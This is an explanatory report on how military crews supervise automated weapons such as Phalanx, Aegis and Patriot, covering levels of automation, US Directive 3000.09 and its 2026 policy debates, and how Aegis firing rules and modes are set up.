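# How small crews supervise automated combat systems, and whether that supervision is human control

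## What is an automated combat system, and what does supervising one mean?

A combat system is the set of linked sensors, computers, displays and weapons that a warship or land-based air-defence battery uses to find and fight targets. In an automated combat system, computers carry out many of the steps between the first radar echo and the shot, and in some modes they carry out all of them. The US Navy put its first automatic close-in gun to sea in 1980, and a few years later the US Army fielded the Patriot missile battery, which can choose and fire on targets by itself. People still sit at the consoles, but their role is mostly what engineers call supervisory control: they set the machine up, watch it and step in when they think it is wrong.

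*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, traces how air defence became automated. Gun crews used to fire at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between units. The long-range bombers of the 1950s and the price of guided missiles ended that practice, because commanders now wanted the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or two at most, at each attacker. At first, computers passed orders and data between units. Later, a command system called Missile Minder recommended which unit should take which target, and Patriot then moved part of the decision logic into the weapon.

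### From detection to engagement

An engagement is the use of a weapon against one target, and it comes near the end of a seven-step process. A sensor detects an object. The computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and supposed identity. The object must then be identified as friendly, hostile or unknown, and crews often rely on an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. The fourth step is threat assessment, which means judging whether the object is heading for something the crew must defend and how soon it will arrive. The system or the crew then assigns a weapon, fires it and assesses the result, since a miss may require a second shot.

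Machines can do all of these steps, but they do some better than others. Detection and tracking are the best established. The Aegis ship system's radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Ranking threats and choosing a launcher are largely calculations from speed, heading and distance. Identification is harder because a radar measures an object's position and movement, which don't show whose it is. Hawley and colleagues blamed misclassified tracks for Patriot's attacks on friendly forces in the two Gulf wars, in which the same batteries also engaged ballistic missiles successfully.

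### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Three systems recur in the literature on supervision, and they differ in how much they leave to people.

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, and judges whether it has destroyed them, without help from another system. An older official description, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, adds that it also ceases fire automatically. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so continuous fire would empty the magazine in about 20 seconds. Sailors watch the gun from control stations. In the current version, these stations let them follow and identify a target by eye before the gun engages, according to the maker's product page, RTX's *Last line of defense*.

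Aegis is a much larger system that connects the radar, command computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, many of which also carry Phalanx. A watch team supervises it from the ship's combat information centre. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), a US Navy article, describes the usual division of labour: computers merge reports from several sensors into one track file, operators select a weapon, and other computers calculate the timing, point of intercept and firing parameters. The crew can delegate more to the computers by entering rules beforehand.

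Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. CSIS's *Patriot*, an overview from a Washington think tank, counts 18 countries that operate it. A battery has a radar, several launchers and one control station. Three soldiers crew that station, according to *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019). One runs the communications, and the other two, an officer and an assistant, supervise the automation. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a class presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Bertuccelli (2004) wrote that the officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and the assistant fires.

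### Supervisory control and its levels

The theory behind this kind of supervision came from research on undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people could operate remote vehicles with mechanical arms. Murky water and poor communications make steering such an arm by hand from the surface slow and clumsy. A computer on the vehicle can help by doing short, limited parts of the work on its own while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it.

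An experimental arm at MIT from the same years shows the pattern on a small scale. The operator could teach it to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn, pulled, and measured the resistance. If the nut still held, the arm repeated these steps. The operator watched and could stop everything with a button or take over by pulling on the control stick. The operator had set the goal and the limits in advance, and the computer determined how many turns the nut needed. A Patriot crew has much the same relationship to its battery, except that the battery's task involves an adversary and may kill someone.

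Sheridan and Verplank also proposed ten levels of automation, which later authors slightly reworded. The table paraphrases the version that Hawley and colleagues adapted from a 1992 book by Sheridan.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Sets out all the possible actions |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves |
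| 6 | Allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts alone, whatever the person does |

Arguments about weapons mostly concern levels 5 and 6. At level 5 a person is "in the loop", and the machine acts only with that person's approval. At level 6 the person is "on the loop", and the machine acts unless someone stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these phrases to official weapon categories and adds a third, "out of the loop", for a weapon that needs no further human intervention once activated. Human-factors researchers call the first two arrangements management by consent and management by exception, respectively.

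But a single number for a combat system's level of automation can mislead, because the system does several kinds of work at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. In the engagement chain, detection and tracking acquire information, identification and threat assessment analyse it, choosing the target and weapon is the decision, and firing carries it out. Checking the result starts the cycle again.

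"In the loop" describes who releases the weapon. A crew that approves every shot is in the loop for the fourth function, even if software supplies nearly everything the crew knows about the target. This dependence on software affects how much the crew's approval is worth. If the software has labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, an officer who approves the shot believes the target is a missile. To catch the mistake, the officer needs another source, such as a radio call or a second radar, and time to consult it.

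The level can also change from one minute to the next. Hawley and colleagues use Sheridan's distinction between sharing control, where person and computer handle different parts of the task at the same time, and trading it, where one hands the task to the other. Two soldiers who question a doubtful track while the computer keeps the rest of the air picture up to date are sharing control. When they switch Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode to meet a ballistic missile, they are trading control. The crew then has the difficult task of deciding when to take control back, which it can judge only if it has kept up with what the machine is doing.

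What, then, does a good supervisor have to be able to do? Hawley and Mares, in a later study of Patriot, answered in terms of the trigger: supervision is effective when soldiers, and not the system, make the final firing decisions. Drzymala and colleagues thought this too narrow. Their own definition for air defence has five parts:

- understanding how the mission, the system's settings and the operators' duties fit together
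- entering or changing settings so that they suit the mission
- monitoring the data and reading it correctly
- responding properly to what it shows
- adapting when conditions change or something new turns up

The broader definition is more useful because two of its five parts apply before any target appears. It also fits what Drzymala and colleagues found when they interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and had them rank eight problems by how badly each could hurt a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first. The sample was small and the ranking reflects opinion, so it cannot show which problem does the most damage in practice.

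### One missile, two modes

A Patriot battery has one mode in which its operators approve shots and another in which they can veto them. Suppose a ballistic missile is falling towards an airfield that the battery defends. The first steps are the same in either mode. The radar detects the missile, and the software tracks it, classifies it, predicts where it will land and ranks it against any other threats. The operators see the result on their screens. According to *FIELD MANUAL NO. 44-85*, the US Army's handbook for Patriot units, the system then either carries out the engagement or waits for the operator's command, depending on the mode.

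In semi-automatic mode, the system waits for the crew to act. The officer checks the track and the predicted point of impact, decides that the missile is real, and has the assistant press the engage button. If they are busy with something else or cannot decide, the interceptor does not launch and the missile hits the airfield.

In automatic mode, the same hesitation allows the launch, because the interceptor fires unless somebody stops it. According to the manual, the operator can override any automatic engagement decision. If the track is a real missile, the crew wants the interceptor to launch. But suppose the track is a returning friendly aircraft that the software has misread. In semi-automatic mode, an inattentive crew would not have fired on it, but in automatic mode the officer has to notice that something is wrong, find a reason to distrust the display and act on it before the launch.

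The choice between the two modes depends partly on whether a commander is more afraid of missing a missile or of shooting at a friendly aircraft. Bertuccelli estimated roughly that a missed missile could kill thousands of people and a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. He suggested that this difference might help explain why crews used automatic mode even though the radar was known to show false targets. This was a student's conjecture, and the comparison would be very different if the aircraft were an airliner. Still, a crew may have sensible reasons for giving up the approval step.

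The crew also has limited time to veto a shot. A system that needs approval will wait as long as the crew takes, even as the missile approaches, but one that fires by default can be stopped only in the interval before it fires. If that interval is too short for a person to read the screen and react, a weapon nominally at level 6 behaves like one at level 7, and the supervisor learns of the shot afterwards.

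### Speed and crew size

Two pressures have pushed militaries towards this arrangement: short warning and simultaneous attacks. Short warning is the better documented. Hawley and colleagues argued that the rising speed of attacking missiles and aircraft had forced air defence to automate more of the engagement. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a US Navy article, described such weapons as built to respond faster than a person can. Simultaneous attacks make the problem worse, because a crew that could deal calmly with one missile may face several at once from different directions.

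The other pressure is the wish for fewer sailors, who need pay, training and space on board. The Navy says much less about this in public descriptions of its weapons. Watermolen comes closest, crediting Aegis with automation that minimizes its dependence on operators, but still gives speed as the purpose. A shortage of time is a reason for automatic fire against a few kinds of target in the last moments of an attack, whereas a smaller crew has to manage throughout the watch, including the long stretches when nothing happens. The U.S. National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting kind of job as one with very high responsibility and very little to do.

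### Fixed rules and machine learning

Most of these systems follow fixed rules and do not learn. Engineers write the rules for classifying tracks and ranking threats, the crew adjusts the settings, and the software applies both in the same way until somebody changes them. Phalanx could run its whole engagement sequence in 1980, long before the current wave of artificial intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy sorts weapons mainly by what the operator does rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Fixed rules can still surprise a crew that does not know them well or that meets a situation the engineers never considered.

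Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, is being introduced at the start of the chain. Watermolen reported that it now speeds up the processing of Aegis radar data by filtering out environmental noise, which helps with small drones that are hard to pick out. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, claims more broadly on its product page, *Aegis Combat System*, that artificial intelligence improves situational awareness, decision making and reaction time. This is sales language, too general to show whether any learned software takes part in choosing targets. US policy requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon system operates.

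In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, a radar filter automates the acquisition and analysis of information, well before any weapon is fired. It still affects supervision, because an operator can question the tracks that appear on the screen but not the echoes that the filter has discarded as noise.

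## How do militaries define human supervision of a weapon?

The United States defines the human role in automated weapons in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive binds the armed services, and the department can change it without asking Congress. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement in 2023.

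The rewrite was partly meant to make the directive's language clearer. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of it, wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to read the directive the same way, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. Three years later, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

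Both versions cover the design, testing, purchase and use of weapons. They leave out cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the single target or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur."

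A weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the missile. An officer who approves every shot because the computer has labelled the target hostile is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the officer cannot check the label.

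In 2023 the department added a definition of "specific target group". A particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular flotilla qualifies, but a type of aircraft does not. This matters for combat systems because a crew can give the computer general instructions. An officer who marks four approaching missiles on a screen has selected a group, but a rule covering any fast, low object from the north only describes a class, and the computer selects the targets.

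The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon by its design. It sets no minimum time for an operator to override the weapon and no maximum number of weapons for one operator to watch. Its wording about unacceptable damage rules out an override that always comes too late, but officials must judge how much damage is unacceptable.

The 2012 version called these weapons "human-supervised" and used the term "human operators". The rewrite dropped "human" from both terms but still defines an operator as a person, so the change does not allow one computer program to count as the supervisor of another.

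### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The department has never defined "appropriate". The standard still lacked a clear definition when senators took it up in 2026 (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

Under this wording, an operator does not have to judge each target separately. It refers to commanders as well as operators, and a commander may exercise judgment hours before a shot by deciding to switch on an automatic mode and setting its limits. The 2023 version makes this clearer by requiring officials who review a proposed weapon to check that people can exercise judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for it, a phrase missing from the 2012 text.

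To support the standard, the display must show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must also test the weapon against an adversary who adapts and certify that operators understand what it can do.

One requirement applies to the weapon itself, which must complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. For example, if a commander sends a missile to search a stretch of sea for an enemy ship for 20 minutes and it finds nothing in that time, it may not search the next stretch without further input from an operator.

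Limits on where and when a weapon may engage are useful to a small crew because they work even when nobody is watching. But they do not protect against misidentification, a common and dangerous error. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, the aircraft may be inside the permitted area at the permitted time, and engaging it would satisfy both limits.

The department changed other wording between the two versions:

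| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other environmental or operational constraints |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Targets for supervised automatic defence without senior review | Anything except humans | "Materiel targets" |
| Automatic defence of a crewed ship without senior review | By weapons on board | By weapons on board or elsewhere on the network |
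| Automatic defence of an uncrewed vessel | Needs senior review | Needs none if an operator supervises |
| Loss of communications with an unmanned platform | A specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons | No specific rule |
| Waiver of senior review in an emergency | Cannot cover the legal review | Contains no such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires a legal review |

The department changed "ensure" to "sufficient confidence," conceding that tests cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat. It made a similar concession in its definition of failure. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not removing all risk by never firing.

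### Which supervised weapons escape senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before units receive them. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Pentagon's head of research for the first approval and its head of acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the testing is realistic.

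The 2012 version of the directive exempted supervised weapons used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves defenders very little time to respond, and a saturation attack sends more weapons at once than they can easily handle. The exempted weapon had to defend a manned installation or the manned platform that carried it, and it could not select humans as targets. The exemption closely fits Phalanx and Patriot, although the directive doesn't name either.

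In 2023 the department widened the exemption. A weapon may now defend a base from another location, or defend a crewed ship over a network, so one ship can fire automatically to protect another. The department also added a separate exemption for supervised weapons that defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". The exemption for defending crewed ships covers only time-critical or saturation attacks, but the new one does not mention this condition. Read literally, it lets an operator-supervised weapon defend an uncrewed boat against a slow, isolated threat without senior review.

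The two versions also describe the permitted targets differently. The 2023 text uses "materiel," the military word for equipment and supplies, so it clearly excludes weapons that pick out individual people. A crewed aircraft is harder to classify because it is equipment with people inside. The directive gives no guidance on this case, so the restriction may not stop an automatic battery from firing at a crewed aircraft.

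An exempt weapon still needs a legal review and must meet the directive's requirements on human judgment, testing and training. The exemption also depends on how a commander uses the weapon. If a commander wanted to use a ship's automatic defensive gun to attack people ashore, senior officials would have to approve the new use.

The exemption for uncrewed vessels may soon apply to many more weapons. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command ready for initial operations by October 2027. The command's mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply.

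### When the link fails

A destroyer's crew is on the same ship as its weapons, but the supervisor of an uncrewed vessel may be far away. An enemy can then block the supervisor's override by jamming the radio link, without physically attacking the vessel.

The 2012 directive addressed part of this problem with a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon could engage only targets that an authorized human operator had already selected. A drone could therefore finish an attack that its operator had ordered before the link was lost.

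The 2023 version omits that rule, but senior officials would have to approve a drone that chose its own targets whenever it lost contact, unless it did so only for an exempt purpose, such as defending the vessel that carries it. Such a drone would have an autonomous mode, and the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those without one. Senior officials could also have approved such a weapon under the 2012 version. That version gave designers an explicit instruction, which they must now work out from the definitions.

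The definitions don't settle whether a weapon defending an uncrewed vessel still counts as operator-supervised if the enemy blocks the link to its operator while the weapon is in automatic mode. One could argue that it does, because its designers gave it an override. But the definition requires that operators be able to intervene even if the weapon system fails, and the directive lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. On that stricter reading, the operator needs another way to stop the weapon, such as a backup link.

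The stricter reading fits the wording better, but an explicit rule would be safer because the people who apply the definition will also be under pressure to keep the vessel from being sunk.

### A gun, a destroyer and an uncrewed vessel

Phalanx, the easiest of the three to classify, is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon because in automatic mode it selects and engages targets without further input while sailors at the control stations can stop it. A crew may choose to approve each engagement instead, but the directive treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous. On a crewed ship under missile attack, the gun is exempt from senior review.

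A weapon labeled "human-supervised" may be supervised well or poorly. The Phalanx gun fires 75 rounds a second, so if a sailor needs two seconds to react and stop it, it will fire 150 rounds first. Whether the sailor stops it before it does unacceptable damage depends on what is in the line of fire.

An Aegis destroyer can move between the directive's categories during one watch. If an officer selects a track and the computer times and guides the shot, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The crew can also enter a doctrine statement, a rule that sets in advance which tracks the system should engage. If the rule covers all tracks with certain features and the system may fire without further approval, the computer selects the targets and the weapon is autonomous.

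The exemption in both versions would have covered the destroyer firing automatically at missiles aimed at itself. Only the 2023 version, which added networked defence, covers firing automatically to protect an aircraft carrier some miles away. Neither version covers an automatic attack on enemy ships beyond the horizon, because that is not the kind of defence the exemption describes.

Whether an uncrewed vessel's missiles count as semi-autonomous weapons depends on what they are for. If an operator ashore selects an enemy ship and orders the launch, the weapon is semi-autonomous. This is true even if the missile finds the ship with its own seeker after launch, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected target when it switches on.

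If the vessel shoots down incoming drones by itself while someone ashore can stop it, the weapon is operator-supervised and, since 2023, exempt from senior review. If it searches for enemy ships and sinks them without an operator selecting each one, it needs both approvals, even if an operator can override it. The same vessel, with the same missiles and remote operator, can fall under all of these rules during one voyage.

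### "Always in the loop"

Pentagon spokespeople often describe the policy in simpler terms. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted an unnamed defence official as saying that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." This is wrong if "in the loop" means that a person approves each engagement. The directive's policy section and definitions don't use the phrase, and the directive expressly covers weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input. It also allows autonomous weapons with no override, if senior officials approve them.

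The official may have been using "human in the loop" more loosely. He or she then assigned responsibility for lawful use to the human operator and the chain of command, and a person always decides to activate the weapon. But by that standard, a Phalanx gun firing by itself has a human in the loop, and the phrase no longer distinguishes a crew that must approve a shot from one that can only stop it.

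Another official told Bloomberg News that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That could be accurate if "AI" means only newer software that learns from data. Older, rule-based guns and missile batteries can select targets in their automatic modes.

A contract dispute in early 2026 partly concerned similar language. Anthropic, an AI company, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in "fully autonomous" weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang described the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion. "Fully autonomous" is not one of the directive's categories. It could mean any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, including a gun with sailors watching it, or only a weapon without an override, which would exclude that gun.

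### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move away from "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

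The chapter is a forecast and does not authorize any weapon. Automatic fire is usually justified as a defence against missiles that arrive within seconds, but the chapter covers joint targeting, which also includes attacks that staffs plan well in advance. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

Britain may be considering a related change, but the evidence is thin. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian summary of the Bloomberg story, mentions in one line a Financial Times report that Britain may let AI choose targets in war. This second-hand mention does not establish which British rule would change or which weapons the change would affect.

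On 5 June, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the secretary of war to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.) The updated directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable and holding commanders accountable.

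The memorandum neither protects nor removes the standard of appropriate human judgment. It comes closest to describing a supervisor's job when it defines "controllability" as the ability to watch how a system works and what results, and to correct it when necessary. A person who watches an automatic weapon and can stop it would meet that definition without approving any of its shots.

In response to the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that using AI to take humans out of the decision would make it easier to kill people, and so to go to war. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. His argument addresses only part of Gallego's concern, because a weapon can reliably do what its designers intended and still give its supervisor no time to object.

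The deadline fell on 3 September. Public reporting into early December gives no sign of a revised directive, so the 2023 version appears to be the latest one available. An unannounced revision could still exist, since the Pentagon approved its targeting doctrine without telling the public.

The department also has trouble applying its existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four reported that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI.

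The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles came from a memo that lacked the force of a directive. But the office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts. Directive 3000.09 separately requires monitoring of autonomous weapons.

Congress may put firmer rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. By Liang's account, the draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." A system would have to:

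- allow human operators to supervise it
- give them a way to intervene or end an engagement
- include a fail-safe that enables manual control
- supply enough data for monitoring
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The draft would go further than the directive, under which senior officials may approve an autonomous weapon that has no override. It would write the existing review process into law, forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and set up a register of failures and near misses. The records could help investigators reconstruct why a system chose the wrong target.

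NOTUS reported that the draft fails to specify what human judgment would look like. That criticism is fair, because the draft lists what a machine must provide to its supervisor but leaves open how long the supervisor needs to think or how many systems one person can watch. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies. It assigned performance checks to the operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

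The House bill is less demanding. It instructs the Pentagon to update its directive and take many of the same issues into account. The House passed it on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A Senate vote to begin debate on that chamber's bill had failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the Senate had not returned to the bill as of mid-November.

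Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a compromise after the Thanksgiving break. If Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and the new Democratic majorities start again. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind most of the Senate's language on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair the committee that would write the next bill.

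## How does a crew set up a system that can fire by itself?

Under the Pentagon's directive, a commander can exercise judgment over a shot hours before anyone fires it. Officers on an Aegis ship start months before a deployment, by writing the rules that the ship's computers will apply to whatever the radar later finds, including the rules for firing without a further command. A monograph from the US Army War College Press (2026) argued that Pentagon policy should cover this earlier work by defining appropriate human judgment for the whole engagement process, instead of focusing narrowly on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

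How much of the setup the crew does depends on the system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American policy group, argued that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That is nearly true of Patriot, whose designers wrote most of its rules, but an Aegis crew can rewrite its system's rules for each voyage.

### What a doctrine statement contains

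Each rule, or doctrine statement, pairs a set of conditions with an action. The conditions are based on what the ship's sensors can measure about a track: its speed, altitude, course, distance and direction from the ship, and its reply to an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. When a track meets the conditions, a computer called Command and Decision carries out the action.

Some doctrine statements only manage the picture on the screens. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described three kinds:

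- IFF doctrine automatically queries the tracks in a chosen area.
- Identification doctrine labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile, using its location, speed, course and IFF reply.
- Drop-track doctrine removes tracks that are probably false, such as echoes from bad weather.

These rules save the crew a lot of work. Airliners fly at fairly predictable speeds and heights, so an identification rule can pick out most of them, which leaves sailors more time for tracks that don't fit. Clearing away false tracks matters even more when the weapons are automatic. The designers of the Ship Self-Defense System, which automates close defence on other American ships, wanted it to engage a target that wasn't there only once in many years, on average.

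Weapons doctrine determines how far the computer may go towards a launch, and it can use the results of other rules. If an identification rule labels a track hostile and a weapons rule fires at hostile tracks, the ship could go from the first echo to a launch without anyone on board judging what the object was.

### Writing, testing and activating the rules

*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) gives the fullest public account of how crews prepare these rules. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS *Ramage*.

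The work begins with a doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis. It considers the ship's likely missions, intelligence about the region and the weapons an opponent there might use. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may need different rules from one bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ. The board recommends a set of doctrine statements, and the captain decides whether to approve them.

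The crew then groups the statements into packages. Non-saturation packages are for times when the watch can examine each possible threat carefully. Saturation packages are for attacks with more weapons than the watch can handle one by one. Galluch could activate his saturation rules with a single button. The crew also checks how the statements in a package overlap, because two rules that work well alone may have an unexpected effect together.

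When the ship reaches its patrol area, the crew tests the weapons doctrine against the real traffic there to find out whether anything harmless would trigger a launch. A hardware control called the Fire Inhibit Switch lets the computer apply its rules to live tracks without any risk of firing. No current can reach the launchers unless someone inserts a key in the switch and turns it from red to green.

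This test is best at catching common problems. If an airliner passes every afternoon at a height and speed that match a rule, the crew will probably notice within days. A friendly jet with a broken transponder, the device that answers the IFF query, is rarer and may not appear during the test.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate that authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the watch. Galluch said he had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no weapons doctrine active, because a crew that has built and tested its rules can switch them on in seconds.

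### Four settings for firing

Aegis has four settings for engagements. In the manual setting, sailors choose the track, prepare the shot and fire. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, the calculation of how to hit the target, but the operator decides whether to fire. In Auto SM, named after the ship's Standard Missile, the computer does almost all the preparation, but a person must still press the button to fire.

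Only Auto-Special lets the ship fire without a further command. Once this mode is active, the ship launches missiles at any track that meets the conditions, unless a sailor stops the engagement. On Sheridan's scale, Auto SM corresponds to level 5 and Auto-Special to level 6.

A ship can use different settings for different kinds of target. The captain can apply Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which leave less time for a decision. The ship may therefore be in several modes at once, and a sailor who comes on watch needs to know all of them.

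Galluch had a team demonstrate the settings for Scharre in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, and a Semi-Auto shot took less than half as long. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds. But the tactical action officer kept the key at red until Galluch ordered it turned, and turned it back right after the launch. Scharre took this as evidence that the crew did not trust the automation and kept firm control of it.

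Instructors ran the demonstration with one target at a time and a visitor in the room, but it shows that a crew can use the key to add an approval step to an automatic mode. With the key at red, nothing launches until an officer turns it to green. In an attack by a dozen missiles, the key would have to stay at green, and from then on the doctrine statements would determine what the ship fired at.

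Galluch said one practical reason for having the automatic setting is that a busy crew can miss some cruise missiles when they arrive from several directions. He thought manual control worked well against one or two threats, but a watch of ten or twelve people may already be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats when the missiles arrive.

### Who sits where

The watch works in the combat information centre, a room of consoles inside the ship. The table shows the positions most important for air defence on American cruisers in the early 2000s. Ships have changed their arrangements since, but the division of duties explains who can change the system's behaviour.

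| Position | Main job in air defence |
|---|---|
| Tactical action officer | Runs the watch and may fire to defend the ship against an imminent attack |
| Anti-air warfare coordinator | Directs the detection and identification of aircraft |
| Radar systems controller | Operates the main radar |
| Electronic warfare control officer | Identifies aircraft by their radar signals |
| Identification supervisor | Sends IFF queries and radios warnings to unknown aircraft |
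| Tactical information coordinator | Exchanges tracks with other ships and aircraft over data links |
| Combat systems coordinator | Enters doctrine statements and switches them on and off |
| Missile systems supervisor | Fires the missiles and operates Phalanx |
| "Red Crown" | Checks the identity of friendly aircraft leaving and returning |

A cruiser in charge of air defence for a carrier group had a second tactical action officer and a second coordinator to look after the group while the first pair looked after the ship.

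This arrangement divides the power to fire among several people. The captain authorizes the doctrine, the combat systems coordinator enters it, and the tactical action officer controls the key. In the manual setting, the missile systems supervisor also has to press a button. Auto-Special removes that step, but people still supply the information, and an operator who notices that a track's IFF reply is missing can warn the officer with the key.

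### Orders that limit the settings

Rules of engagement limit which of the software's rules a captain may activate. These orders set out when forces may fire and at whom. They come from higher commanders and change with the political situation. Kahn and colleagues listed other controls that work alongside them: criteria for self-defence, orders that assign airspace to friendly aircraft, and weapons control status.

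Weapons control status is a short order about how sure a crew must be before it fires. In general American usage, it has three levels:

- Weapons free: crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

Weapons free and weapons tight differ in how they treat unknown tracks, which make up many of the hard cases. A doctrine statement that tells the system to fire at anything fast that doesn't reply to IFF suits weapons free. The same statement is doubtful under weapons tight, because a missing IFF reply does not show that an aircraft is hostile. The captain would have to narrow the conditions until almost nothing but an attack could meet them, or choose a setting that requires a sailor to fire.

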